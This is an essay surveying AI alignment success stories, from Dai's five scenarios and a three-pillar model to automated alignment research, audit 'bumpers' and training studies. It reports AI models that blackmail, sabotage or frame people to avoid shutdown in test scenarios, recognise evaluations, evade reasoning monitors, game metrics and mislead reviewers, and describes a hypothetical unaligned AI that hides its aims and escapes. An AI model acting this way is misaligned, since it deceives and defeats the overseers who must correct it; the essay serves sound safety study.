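# Success stories for AI alignment: from a technical solution to adoption by every frontier developer and the prevention of unaligned AI

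## What a success story for AI alignment has to show

A success story for AI alignment describes how the world gets from today to a lasting state in which no powerful AI takes control against human wishes, and who does what at each step. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, even when it could do otherwise unobserved. A system that behaves well only while someone is checking is not aligned in this sense, though it may still be useful.

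Frontier developers are the companies and state projects that train AI systems at or near the highest current capability. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task. Takeover-capable AI is AI that could seize control from humanity if it tried. An AI could be takeover-capable without being superintelligent, for example because it is exceptionally good at breaking into computer systems, or because people have already put it in charge of a great many of them. A takeover-capable AI would not necessarily try to take over. An aligned AI may well have that ability, and the worry is about an unaligned AI that has it.

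### Three links, and how the chain can break

Suppose that a laboratory finds a training method that reliably produces aligned AI but adds three months to the work on each new model. The laboratory applies the method to its own takeover-capable AI and publishes the details. A rival four months behind reads the publication, doubts that the danger is real, and decides to spend the three months catching up instead. It trains an equally capable AI without the method. That AI has aims that nobody intended, hides them until it has copied itself beyond the company's reach, and then takes control. Meanwhile, the laboratory's aligned AI has been doing what its customers ask, mostly drug design and bookkeeping. Nobody told it to stop the rival, and it might not have been able to if they had.

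The laboratory solved alignment and the catastrophe came anyway. So a complete success story needs three links: someone finds a technical solution, every frontier developer uses it, and nobody later builds an equally capable AI without it. For short, these are solution, adoption and prevention. The imagined rival broke adoption. Had it taken up the method, prevention could still have failed ten years later, when cheaper computing let some company far from today's frontier train a takeover-capable AI and skip the safety step to save money. (The three months are an example of an alignment tax, the extra cost of an aligned system over an unaligned one.)

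A four-month gap between rivals is realistic. In late November 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic had put off training its next model until at least January. In the announcement, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a six-week delay very substantial because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. With rivals this close, a careful developer that races may cause the catastrophe itself, but waiting may only leave the decision to someone less careful.

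A world in which every developer has aligned its AI might still be unstable. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, a contributor to alignment work expects developers to succeed at making AI follow its owner's intentions, but hesitates to continue that work. In this view, the world could survive with a handful of superintelligences under a few different governments, but not indefinitely, unless the AIs find ways to coordinate that no human has thought of.

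Katzke and Bullock, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis in 2024, give a rough figure for how long success has to last. They call a success story of this kind a "theory of victory", a term from military strategy, and divide it into an endgame (the state one wants to reach) and a strategy for getting there. In the endgame, the expected time until AI causes an existential catastrophe should be several hundred or several thousand years. They want the risk to be negligible, not just low, because any steady risk adds up. At 1% a year, the chance of getting through a century is about 37%, and of getting through five centuries less than 1%. At 0.1% a year, the expected time to catastrophe is a thousand years, which meets their standard, but the risk over the first century is still nearly 10%. By the same standard, they don't count the long period without nuclear war as a success,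 because deterrence works only as long as the nuclear powers behave like rational agents.

Katzke and Bullock add that an endgame should keep humanity's options open. A world that is safe from AI takeover but permanently stuck under a bad or even mediocre government would fail that test. *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues, looks for ways to avoid three dangers: takeover by misaligned AI, wars that grow out of competition over AI, and the concentration of power in a small group that controls it. A success story for alignment has to deal with takeover, but readers can fairly ask how it affects the other two dangers, because some of the strongest ways of preventing a takeover, such as giving one project power over all the others, would make them worse.

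### Forecasts, research agendas and company policies

Several other kinds of document resemble success stories but serve a different purpose. A forecast, for example, describes what will probably happen. The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios, has produced both a forecast and a plan. The summary that Manuel reposted presents the forecast, *AI 2027*, as the writers' "best guess" about the impact of superhuman AI over the next decade. In a footnote, which a commenter signing as S.K. quotes in *se gyges response to ai 2027*, the writers refuse to mix prediction with recommendation and say they hope the events will not happen. The group calls its plan, *AI 2040*, "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

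One cannot refute a success story just by showing that it is unlikely. The better test is whether the people in it could do what it requires of them, and whether the result would last if they did. Convergence Analysis still requires a strategy to be plausible, which rules out persuading every major AI company to stop at once voluntarily. The strategy must also prescribe action, which rules out hoping that an unforeseen technical barrier will halt AI for good. Since nobody knows how soon dangerous systems will arrive or how hard alignment will be, a robust strategy will probably specify different endgames for different circumstances.

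A research agenda covers less than a success story. It sets out a technical problem and some methods for working on it, so it contributes to the solution link, but it often doesn't address adoption or prevention. This gap led Wei Dai, a computer engineer and long-standing participant in debates on AI safety, to collect success stories in 2019. Dai observed that researchers would describe their goal as "safe and efficient AIs" but mean quite different things by it. Asking in what scenario their work would end up helping reveals these differences. One reader objected that the field was too young for this to matter, since most technical work could serve most scenarios. Another participant partly agreed but replied that a good deal of research does presuppose a particular story. For example, work on safe oracles, which are AIs that only answer questions, makes most sense for someone who expects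 to use an oracle for one decisive purpose.

Company safety policies have the opposite limitation. They are concrete about conduct, but each covers only one company. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is unusually open about this. One column of its central table lists what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors, and another lists what the entire industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk reliably low. Once AI can automate or dramatically speed up AI research, Anthropic's own plan includes ambitious security projects and comprehensive logs of its internal AI development, which AI systems search for signs of trouble. The industry column is more demanding. Every frontier developer should be able to argue strongly that even a team backed by a leading state could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models have no dangerous goals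 of their own or are otherwise unlikely to cause one by themselves.

Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to the recommendations in the industry column unilaterally, because if one developer paused while others pressed on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It has made some commitments that apply if it can be confident that competitors are doing the same. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company's earlier policy had presented some of these industry-wide recommendations as unilateral commitments. The current document is a plan for a single developer, together with a list of what the rest would need to do. Anthropic thinks the best way to get them to do it is for outside bodies to judge every relevant developer's safety arguments. A success story has to explain who would create such bodies and how they would bind an unwilling rival.

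### Five stories from 2019

Dai credited Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, with first using "success story" in this sense, then described five stories that had circulated in the field for years.

In the sovereign singleton story, an autonomous superintelligence takes over the world and optimises it according to some specification of human values. Its builders intend this takeover, so the specification has to be right.

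The pivotal tool is an AI that answers questions or carries out set tasks. Its owners use it for a pivotal act, a single action that stops others from building unaligned AI, and then it waits for further instructions.

A corrigible contender acts on the short-term preferences of some person or group, as it understands them, and has no long-term preferences of its own. It has to compete effectively for resources and influence against similar AIs that serve other people and against any unaligned AIs that exist.

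In the "interim quality-of-life improver" story, the great powers have agreed to limit the development or deployment of AI. Researchers use the time to work out how to build an AI that is both very capable and very safe. Meanwhile, people benefit from limited, relatively safe AIs that cure diseases and solve technical problems.

Finally, a project may turn a small lead into a large one by building research assistants, AIs that speed up its work on safety or capability or earn money for more computing and staff. Dai saw this as a way to reach one of the other four endings, not as an ending itself.

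The comparison that Dai drew up is still useful, and most of it fits in a small table.

| | Sovereign singleton | Pivotal tool | Corrigible contender | Interim quality-of-life improver | Research assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the safety problem | Very high | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Reliance on human safety | Low | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Capability advantage required | High | High | None | None | Low |
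| Tolerates a loss of capability | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Some |
| Assumes strong global coordination | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Only a few people have access | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The row on loss of capability is there because most ways of making an AI safe also make it somewhat slower, more expensive or less able than an unaligned AI built with the same resources. The owners of a pivotal tool can accept this because they start far ahead of everyone else. A tool that works at half the speed it might have is still the best in the world, and once it has done its work, there are no competitors left to catch up. A corrigible contender, however, has to compete with unaligned systems for as long as they exist, so even a small disadvantage can add up. Suppose that aligned and unaligned AIs start with equal resources, that the unaligned ones increase theirs by 12% a year, and that safety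 measures hold the aligned ones to 10%. After fifty years the aligned share has fallen from a half to under 30%, and it is still falling. The quality-of-life improver can also be slow, in its case because the powers have agreed to hold everybody back.

"Human safety", which puzzled several of Dai's readers, concerns whether the people in charge of an AI have sound enough judgement and values to be trusted with what it can do. An obedient AI might give its users power faster than their moral development can keep up with, or, while trying to help, produce philosophical arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. A sovereign singleton has a low rating for reliance on human safety because it no longer depends on anybody's daily decisions, whereas a pivotal tool does whatever its owners say. One reader thought the tool's rating should also be low, assuming that highly competent and cautious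 people would control it. Another participant replied that this assumption makes human failings less likely to cause trouble, but the story still relies just as much on their absence. That seems right, and it is a good reason to ask of any plan centred on a small group what happens if the group is worse than expected. Dai described the ratings for human safety and difficulty as subjective.

Only the quality-of-life story assumes strong global coordination. Shah, whom Dai had named as the story's likely source, was not sure this is necessary and left open how much coordination it needs. Weak coordination may be enough if the limited AIs are as competitive as unaligned ones, because nobody would then have much reason to build unaligned AI. But if very powerful unaligned AI is easy to build, only strong coordination will prevent it.

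The five stories cover the three links unevenly. The sovereign singleton and the pivotal tool rely almost entirely on the technical solution, and the winning AI then secures adoption and prevention by force. Adoption is fairly easy in the corrigible contender story, since every developer would be willing to use a safe AI that costs nothing extra. But that story has no prevention link. Unaligned AIs may continue to exist, and the hope is to outcompete them. In the quality-of-life story, governments provide prevention first, and the full solution comes later. One reader also found it confusing that each story is named after the kind of AI in it. This is a reasonable complaint, because two laboratories could build the same obedient AI and have quite different ideas about what should happen next.

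### The three-pillar model

A 2022 model, which grew out of a conversation with the alignment researcher Nate Soares, starts from the conditions for success and doesn't specify the events that would meet them. Its background assumption is that if anyone deploys an unaligned artificial general intelligence (AGI), it will almost certainly kill everybody. Avoiding that outcome takes enough success on some combination of three pillars.

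Technical alignment is the ability to build an AGI that is safe to deploy and to tell whether one has succeeded. Strong success would mean having a freely available solution with no clear drawbacks before anyone can deploy an AGI. Partial success would mean the solution arrives months or years after the first developer could have deployed one, and failure would mean it might take decades more.

The pillar of deployment decisions concerns whether the people who could release an AGI understand the danger, can tell a true solution from a false one, and can hold back. A single developer who gets this wrong is enough for failure.

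Coordination concerns the pressure on those people to deploy AGI before they are ready. In the strongest case, governments agree almost unanimously that deploying unaligned AGI would be a disaster and put strict controls on computing. In weaker cases, a few companies cooperate, or one of them has a comfortable lead, so nobody feels forced to deploy early.

In the model, survival requires a total of 100 points across the pillars. Scores of 33, 33 and 34 are enough, and so are 90, 5 and 5, so more success on one pillar can make up for less on another. In one illustration, researchers happen to find a complete solution that is easy to adapt and send it to every laboratory in the world. Competition is fierce and leadership is poor, but even poor leaders can see that the solution works, and they use it. In another, the American and Chinese governments both understand the danger but reach no real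 agreement, and hardly anyone is working on the right technical problem. Each side knows that releasing its AGI would destroy the world, so neither does, and the stalemate lasts fifty years, until emulated human minds find the solution. Substitution has limits, however, because even a cheap and easy solution does nothing until developers adopt it.

Progress on one pillar can also add points to another. Suppose a technical advance worth 60 points let people reliably read an AGI's mind. Leaders could then easily decide what to deploy, and spreading knowledge of the technique might be enough to add another 60 points under deployment decisions. This dependence is one reason multiplying separate probabilities for the pillars would give a misleading chance of success.

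The model's failure scenarios are more instructive than its arithmetic. In one, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has a giant alignment team with the right incentives and has almost finished an aligned AGI when it receives false intelligence that Microsoft is about to deploy its own AGI. DeepMind's chief executive reasons that DeepMind's system is more likely to turn out well than Microsoft's, and deploys it without being quite sure that it is ready. The system is not ready, and everyone dies. The case is disturbing because the decision was reasonable given what the chief executive believed. The technical work was good and the leadership was careful, and DeepMind would not have needed to hurry if it had had better information about Microsoft.

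In another scenario, coordination holds. The American government dominates the field, can see who is building AGI, attacks unauthorised projects with cyberweapons, and is fairly sure that nobody else can build one. Then voters elect a president who believes an AGI will be safe if people are nice to it during training. The president orders the most submissive laboratory to train and deploy one, and humanity loses. The central control that keeps rivals out also makes one person's mistake enough to cause this outcome.

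In both cases, two partial successes fall short because the remaining pillar fails completely. This doesn't quite fit a model that adds the pillars together. If pillars traded off point for point, a somewhat better alignment team at DeepMind should have made up for the bad intelligence, but in the story it would have done so only by finishing before the false report came in. Strength in one pillar tends to help only when it reduces how much depends on the weak one. The model's author raised similar doubts, asking whether "50% success" means anything and whether some pillars matter more than others, and suspected that the model might break down under scrutiny. Even without the numbers, the model works well enough for finding what a plan leaves out.

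### When the deadline falls

Readers of the model challenged its background assumption. One asked what happens if people keep the first generation or two of AGI under control, for instance by restricting what the systems may do, by catching most deception with good enough interpretability tools (methods for reading a model's internal workings), or because capabilities rise very gradually. Deploying an unaligned AGI would then be dangerous but not fatal, and many other safeguards would start to matter: cybersecurity that keeps rogue agents away from resources and weapons, sharing of incident reports between laboratories, defences against biological attack, and a general ability to detect and fight AIs that seek power.

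Another commenter proposed a specific fix based on the views of Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher. Christiano agrees with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known pessimist about alignment, that developers must get alignment right on the first "critical" try, meaning the first AI capable of taking over. He disagrees that developers can learn nothing from earlier experiments and failures. In the revised version, the point of no return is the first AI capable of takeover, and less capable unaligned systems may exist before it. All three pillars must still be in place by then, but earlier AIs can help the world build them. They can do some of the alignment research, public demonstrations of their misalignment can make leaders more cautious, and accidents short of disaster can push rival developers to cooperate.

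The deadline also becomes movable, which may be the more important change. Weaker AIs could make a takeover harder, for example by strengthening computer security or by filling the economic niches into which an unaligned AI would otherwise expand. An AI would then need to be more capable to take over, and the critical try would come later. Christiano thinks such measures could postpone the deadline significantly, though not forever. Early AI can also bring the deadline closer by doing damage that leaves people less able to respond. The model's author replied that their own thinking had shifted toward Christiano's view.

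The revised version is more useful for a success story because it gives people something to do before the critical moment. But it may place the deadline too late. Anthropic has a separate threshold for AI systems that have access to sensitive assets and could plausibly carry out irreversible sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. The company expects this to matter first inside AI companies, where a model may have the chance to influence how its successors are trained and tamper with the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe. A model could do this without being capable of takeover. If it is unaligned and nobody notices, its sabotage could leave the first takeover-capable AI unaligned but with good test results.

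## A technical solution, and how anyone would know it works

Even after an AI passes every test, its developer still has to ask whether the tests could have caught sabotage of that kind. People use "solving alignment" for achievements of very different sizes, so how much more the developer must establish before claiming to have done it depends on which achievement is meant.

### What "solved" could mean

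In the weakest sense, a technical solution is a safe AI of about human level that helps with research, though developers may have to watch it closely and keep it away from some kinds of work. In a stronger sense, it is an AI that can be trusted to align its successors. People would then rely on its judgement in work they cannot fully check, so it has to be competent as well as honest. In the strongest sense, it is an alignment method that works for superintelligence.

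*What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, defines a solution by four conditions. Safety means avoiding a loss of control, in which AIs that seek power in unintended ways become the dominant actors on the planet. Benefits means that some people have access to the main good things superintelligence could do, whether or not they choose to use them. Creation means that someone has built superintelligent agents, and Elicitation means that people can safely get those agents to use their main beneficial abilities. Carlsmith considers the problem avoided rather than solved if nobody ever builds such agents, and handled if people build them but can trust them only with some tasks, such as mathematics.

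This definition requires more than a trustworthy research assistant but less than a method that works at every level of capability. One safe superintelligence is enough, even a minimal one. Carlsmith reasons that if such an AI tries its hardest and reports that it cannot find a safe way to go further, people would not have done better alone. The definition also does not require lasting safety. A developer could meet it and still be too late, because a rogue AI is already loose or reckless rivals hold most of the power.

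Adoption and prevention place different requirements on a technical solution. For adoption, the method has to work on whatever AI developers are building at the time, and they have to be willing to accept the burden it adds. Carlsmith calls this "adequately competitive safety", meaning an alignment tax low enough, given the actual competition, that no loss of control follows. The requirements for prevention depend on the approach. If governments hold AI development at around human level, safe research assistants are enough while the limit lasts. A developer that plans a handoff, letting AI systems manage further AI development, needs AI that is fit to align its successors. If aligned AIs must stop or outcompete unaligned superintelligences, the method has to work on superintelligence and keep working as both sides improve.

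### Using each AI to align the next

One leading proposal for reaching the strongest standard is to bootstrap by aligning a modest system, using it to help align a stronger one, and repeating. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, set out the steps in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*.

Researchers begin with a system called Agent 0 and satisfy themselves that it is not scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden objective. Many copies of Agent 0 then help them find ways to align a somewhat more capable Agent 1. The team combines its evidence into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that Agent 1 is not scheming. If the estimate is high enough, the developer deploys Agent 1, which joins the team that aligns and assesses Agent 2. People do a smaller share of the work each time. Researchers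 hope that if each increase in capability is small, each agent will be able to align the next.

The obvious danger is that Agent 0 is scheming after all and sabotages the research. The team might also fail to find a way to align the next agent, but then it would at least know that it had failed. Bowkis and colleagues are more interested in a failure that requires no ill will from any AI, in which the research looks convincing and the assessment is favourable, but both contain a mistake that nobody has noticed.

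They expect such mistakes because much of alignment research consists of tasks that lack clear criteria, and human judgement on these tasks is also systematically flawed. Nobody can safely give a powerful AI the chance to cause a catastrophe and see what it does. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how well the results predict what a powerful AI would do if it had that chance. In most sciences, later experiments expose a bad judgement. Physicists, for example, believed for decades in the luminiferous aether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, before giving it up. An alignment team with a similarly mistaken belief may deploy a misaligned AI before anyone runs the experiment that would correct it.

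A team can also reach a wrong conclusion by combining results that are each correct. Suppose it runs five tests, each of which misses a scheming model 10% of the time. If the tests are independent, all five will miss it once in 100,000 cases. But suppose that in 5% of cases the model realises it is being tested, and all five tests fail for that reason. Each test still misses the model about 10% of the time, but the chance that all five miss it is now 5%, which is 5,000 times the figure the team would get by assuming independence.

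An error of this kind enters the chain when the team accepts a wrong assessment of Agent 1. Agent 1 then helps design the tests for Agent 2 and interpret their results. This work is suspect if Agent 1 is misaligned, but even an honest Agent 1 will apply the team's mistaken idea of good evidence to a more dangerous system if it has learned that idea. Bowkis and colleagues therefore want each assessment to also cover whether people will be able to judge the new agent's research well enough to assess the agent after it.

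Human researchers make undetected errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues think AI researchers' errors will be harder to find. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Copies of one model share blind spots. AI researchers also make mistakes that no reviewer would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes a small real example of a missed problem, found in the logs of a fairly successful automated research run at Arcadia Impact. The researcher in charge knew the task well but had missed that one of the AI workers spent some of its time gaming the metric.

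Bowkis and colleagues see two possible remedies. Developers could train agents on tasks that people can check and rely on the skill carrying over to tasks people cannot check. Or they could break a hard judgement into parts that people can supervise, though existing schemes for doing this have no good way to combine correlated evidence. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith is more hopeful, because AI researchers that are good at experiments can do a huge amount of work on the evaluation methods themselves. That seems right for methods whose accuracy people can measure, but this work helps less with deciding whether the measurements will still apply to the next agent.

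### Catching failures without deep understanding

Bootstrapping has to start with an Agent 0 that is safe enough to use, and no theory can yet certify that an agent is safe enough. In Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, the alignment researcher Samuel Bowman proposes a way to proceed without such a theory. The title refers to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter.

Developers fine-tune a model (train it further after its initial training on text) to be helpful, harmless and honest, and audit it several times during the process. The audits combine many methods, including inspecting the model's internal workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour. When an audit finds a warning sign, the team looks for an approximate cause, such as a faulty reward or a batch of badly labelled data. It then rewinds the training as far as necessary, changes something and tries again.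 Once a model passes the audits without warning signs, the developer releases it gradually and keeps monitoring it. If the attempts keep failing in the same way, the team changes its plans and explains as well as it can why alignment looks intractable.

The approach depends on two guesses about early human-level AI: that the loop will end after a reasonably small number of attempts, and that a model which passes at the end is very likely to be aligned. Bowman doesn't think any single check is good enough, but expects half a dozen well-built ones to catch any plausible dangerous model of that generation. To evade them all, a model would have to keep its intention out of its written reasoning and its internal representations, and tell real opportunities to misbehave from the many artificial ones.

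Two of those obstacles have become weaker. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's report that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed more signs of recognising evaluations than the model before it and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI notes that the evasion findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade, and that its Astra models break safety restrictions less often overall than an earlier model. It still concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading a model's reasoning. A model that can both recognise tests and hide misbehaviour from these monitors weakens several bumpers at once, which is the correlated failure in the five-test example.

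Bowman acknowledges other limits. Every pass through the loop selects slightly for models that the audits cannot catch. With a full set of excellent checks, a team might repeat the loop thousands of times without much harm, but with two or three checks and bad luck, a handful of rounds could produce a misaligned model that passes. Each correction may also mean discarding a large part of an expensive training run, so the plan depends on competitors or regulators leaving enough time for it. Bowman also expects both guesses to start failing for systems substantially better than people at reasoning. The hope is that by then, early human-level AIs can do a large part of the safety research. Bumpers are therefore a way to obtain the first agents in the bootstrapping chain, and the later ones still need a better method.

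### Does alignment training generalise?

Both approaches work only if good behaviour in training carries over to situations the training did not cover. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, using a known failure. In fictional scenarios, some Claude models would sabotage research, frame somebody for a crime, or blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged over these three kinds of scenario.

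The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 generated examples in which an assistant faced a very similar temptation and didn't give in, but misbehaviour fell only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, or about 1% with a larger set of 85 million tokens (the word fragments in which developers measure text). In the most efficient training data, which was quite unlike the test, a user has an ethical dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. Three million tokens of this advice reduced misbehaviour as much as the 85 million had. Most of the benefit came from having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

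In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement from training on such documents also lasted through later reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results on tasks.

The obvious remedy, training directly on cases like the test, can bring the measured rate of misbehaviour close to zero, but it left misbehaviour on separate audits unchanged. That failure matters as much for a success story as the success of the advice, because a developer that trained this way would get a better score on a test that had become a less reliable measure. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating, and they can't rule out scenarios in which Claude would take catastrophic action.

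Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, shows the danger of training on the test. Anthropic trained it on cases like those in the blackmail scenario, and its blackmail rate fell close to zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods instead.

The newer methods have their own problem: a model trained on the constitution answers differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what it believes itself. The difference persists even in Claude Opus 4.5, and Kutasov and colleagues take it as a sign that the model has not fully adopted the character described in its training.

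### Can AI do the research?

The most direct evidence on bootstrapping comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They gave teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents one alignment failure at a time, such as deception, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes) or power seeking. The agents read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on small open models, with about half an hour on one chip per attempt. They could see each other's results and worked for up to 48 hours.

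The scoring was designed to resist tricks. For each benchmark, the evaluator computed how much of the distance between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed:

(score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

It then took the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, so a method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scores zero. It excluded methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and the researchers withheld a further benchmark from the agents to test generalisation.

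The agents made progress on all ten failures, and their best methods also worked on the hidden benchmark and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight human researchers, with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, had up to eight hours each to develop an idea for comparison. They covered seven of the failures, and the best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers 20%, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. The comparison somewhat favored the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. But agents that started from a human idea did no better than when they chose their own direction.

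Chen and colleagues also tried something close to a single step of the chain. Claude Sonnet 5 had to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. It tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, brought the model to 65% on a behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the released version, which had full alignment training. This is impressive for so little data, but the capability gap was tiny (158 against 156 on a common index), the audit covered only the ten failures, and people had already decided what counted as a failure.

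The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model hoping for a lucky score, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about what its method did. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating. They point out that these agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

All of this concerns failures that people can already measure. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues likewise found that agents outperformed people at training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision, a problem where results can also be scored. Results are much weaker in research that has no score and needs someone to judge it.

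*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell a good proposal for safety research from a poor one. Experienced researchers rated AI-written proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals on which the raters felt confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five. Another researcher's ratings would favour the same proposal as the raters an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the raters 60% of the time, and almost all the others were statistically indistinguishable from chance. Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about four of the other 18 right.

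Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were at the frontier on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. One reader of *TASTE* also objected that the test was unfair to both the people and the model, since the people seem to have spent around ten minutes on each proposal and the model could not search the web. More fundamentally, if Bowkis and colleagues are right that human judgement is flawed on exactly these questions, a model that always agreed with the experts would have learned their mistakes too.

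Another benchmark, *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026), took experiments from published machine learning papers and planted a flaw in a copy of each. Claude Opus 5 picked the sounder design in 77.9% of 1,858 pairs. Models tended to prefer a flawed design when it looked more specific, transparent or conventional, qualities that would also reassure a busy human reviewer. In *TasteVal* (2026), by contrast, models designed experiments and drew conclusions on eight tasks with easily verified results, and the best model exceeded a baseline set by 24 experts. AI research ability is growing fastest where mistakes are easy to notice. Capability research has more work of this kind than alignment research, so automation could widen the gap between them.

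### The part that most plans may miss

Nate Soares would not find these successes very comforting. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), he reviewed a series of well-known proposals and argued that nearly all of them fail to address the central problem. He expects an AI's abilities to generalise far beyond its training at some point, because skill at reasoning helps in every field, but he sees no such reason for its good behaviour to generalise. He usually compares this to evolution, which selected human ancestors for leaving descendants. That worked tolerably until human intelligence increased sharply and people invented contraception.

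If this is right, years of good behaviour in weaker models are poor evidence about the first AI that could take over. It also threatens bootstrapping, because an AI too weak to be dangerous may also be too weak to solve the hard part of alignment. By the time an AI can solve it, its aims may already have diverged from the intended ones as it became more capable.

Those who think current methods may be enough mostly reply that the first goal is closer than Soares assumes. Bowman argues that existing techniques can, at least in ideal circumstances, align early human-level AI adequately, and that such systems will differ from today's in degree more than in kind. Kutasov and colleagues found that advice to users about their dilemmas did carry over to an AI acting alone, which gives this view some support. Carlsmith questions how exact the aims have to be, because the worry that anything short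 of perfect values leads to disaster assumes an AI that pursues its goals without limit and cannot be corrected. Firm prohibitions, restrictions on what the AI can do and a willingness to accept correction might together make an imperfect superintelligence safe and useful.

These replies are reasonable about early human-level AI, but they don't refute Soares on what comes afterwards. Bowman expects the bumpers to stop working at about the point Soares expects the trouble to begin. They disagree about whether AIs will first go through a period of being capable enough to do the hard research and still safe enough to ask. Such a period is likely if capability rises gradually, and a deliberate slowdown like the one in *AI 2040* could lengthen it. Even then, someone has to judge whether the AIs' answer is correct, and the *TASTE* results give little reason to leave that to the AIs for now.

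### Recognising a true solution

A correct solution must also be distinguishable from incorrect ones. Decision-makers who cannot tell the difference have no reason to choose the correct one, and an incorrect one will often be cheaper and ready sooner. The president in the three-pillar model, for example, mistakenly thought that being nice to an AGI during training would make it safe.

How convincing a test is depends partly on what people believed before it. If an aligned model passes a set of audits 95% of the time and a misaligned one passes 30% of the time, a developer that gave its method a 50% chance of working would raise that to 76% after a pass. A rival that gave the method a 10% chance would raise that to only 26%. Both estimates are reasonable. More audits with the same weakness would not resolve the disagreement, but an audit that misaligned models rarely pass would. If they passed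 only 1% of the time, even the rival would be more than 90% confident after a pass.

So a developer that wants to persuade a doubtful rival should offer tests that a false solution would probably fail. The most useful tests may be ones that the rival designs. Bowman recommends exercises in which a red team with full knowledge of the checks builds a deliberately misaligned model meant to pass them. A competitor that would like to avoid adopting the method has as strong a motive as anyone to do this well. If the checks keep catching its planted models while passing properly trained ones, the competitor has evidence that no report from the developer could provide. The evidence would still be indirect, as Bowman says of all such exercises, because the red team can try only a few of the many ways a model could be misaligned.

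The rival should also be able to repeat the result on its own models. Chen and colleagues have published their code and benchmarks, which makes this fairly easy in their case. Kutasov and colleagues warn that they developed their methods around Anthropic's training systems and that the methods may depend on details they have not documented. A method that works at only one company could be sound, but outsiders would have trouble telling it from a lucky result. It would help if the developer stated in advance what the rival should find, including where the method should fail. The automated researchers in Chen's experiment similarly had to write up each method before seeing its score, and could not change the text afterwards.

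Proof that the method works will not persuade a rival that doubts the danger to adopt it. Such a rival needs to see its own model misbehave in conditions its engineers accept as realistic. That may be easier to arrange than a proof of safety, since one clear instance is enough. Carlsmith is moderately hopeful about such developers, because nearly everyone has a basic interest in not losing control of their AI, and better information may change what a careless developer does.

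## How the leading developer pays for safety

The leading developer encounters each new danger first, so it usually has to be the first to spend resources on dealing with it. It mainly spends its lead time, which is how long it could pause development before a rival caught up.

### Reducing the tax and paying it

The alignment tax is the extra money, delay or lost capability that a developer may have to accept to make a system aligned. LessWrong's *alignment tax* entry describes two extremes. With no tax, an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. With the maximum tax, aligning a system removes everything that made it useful, so the choice is between an unaligned AI and no AI. The actual tax is probably somewhere in between.

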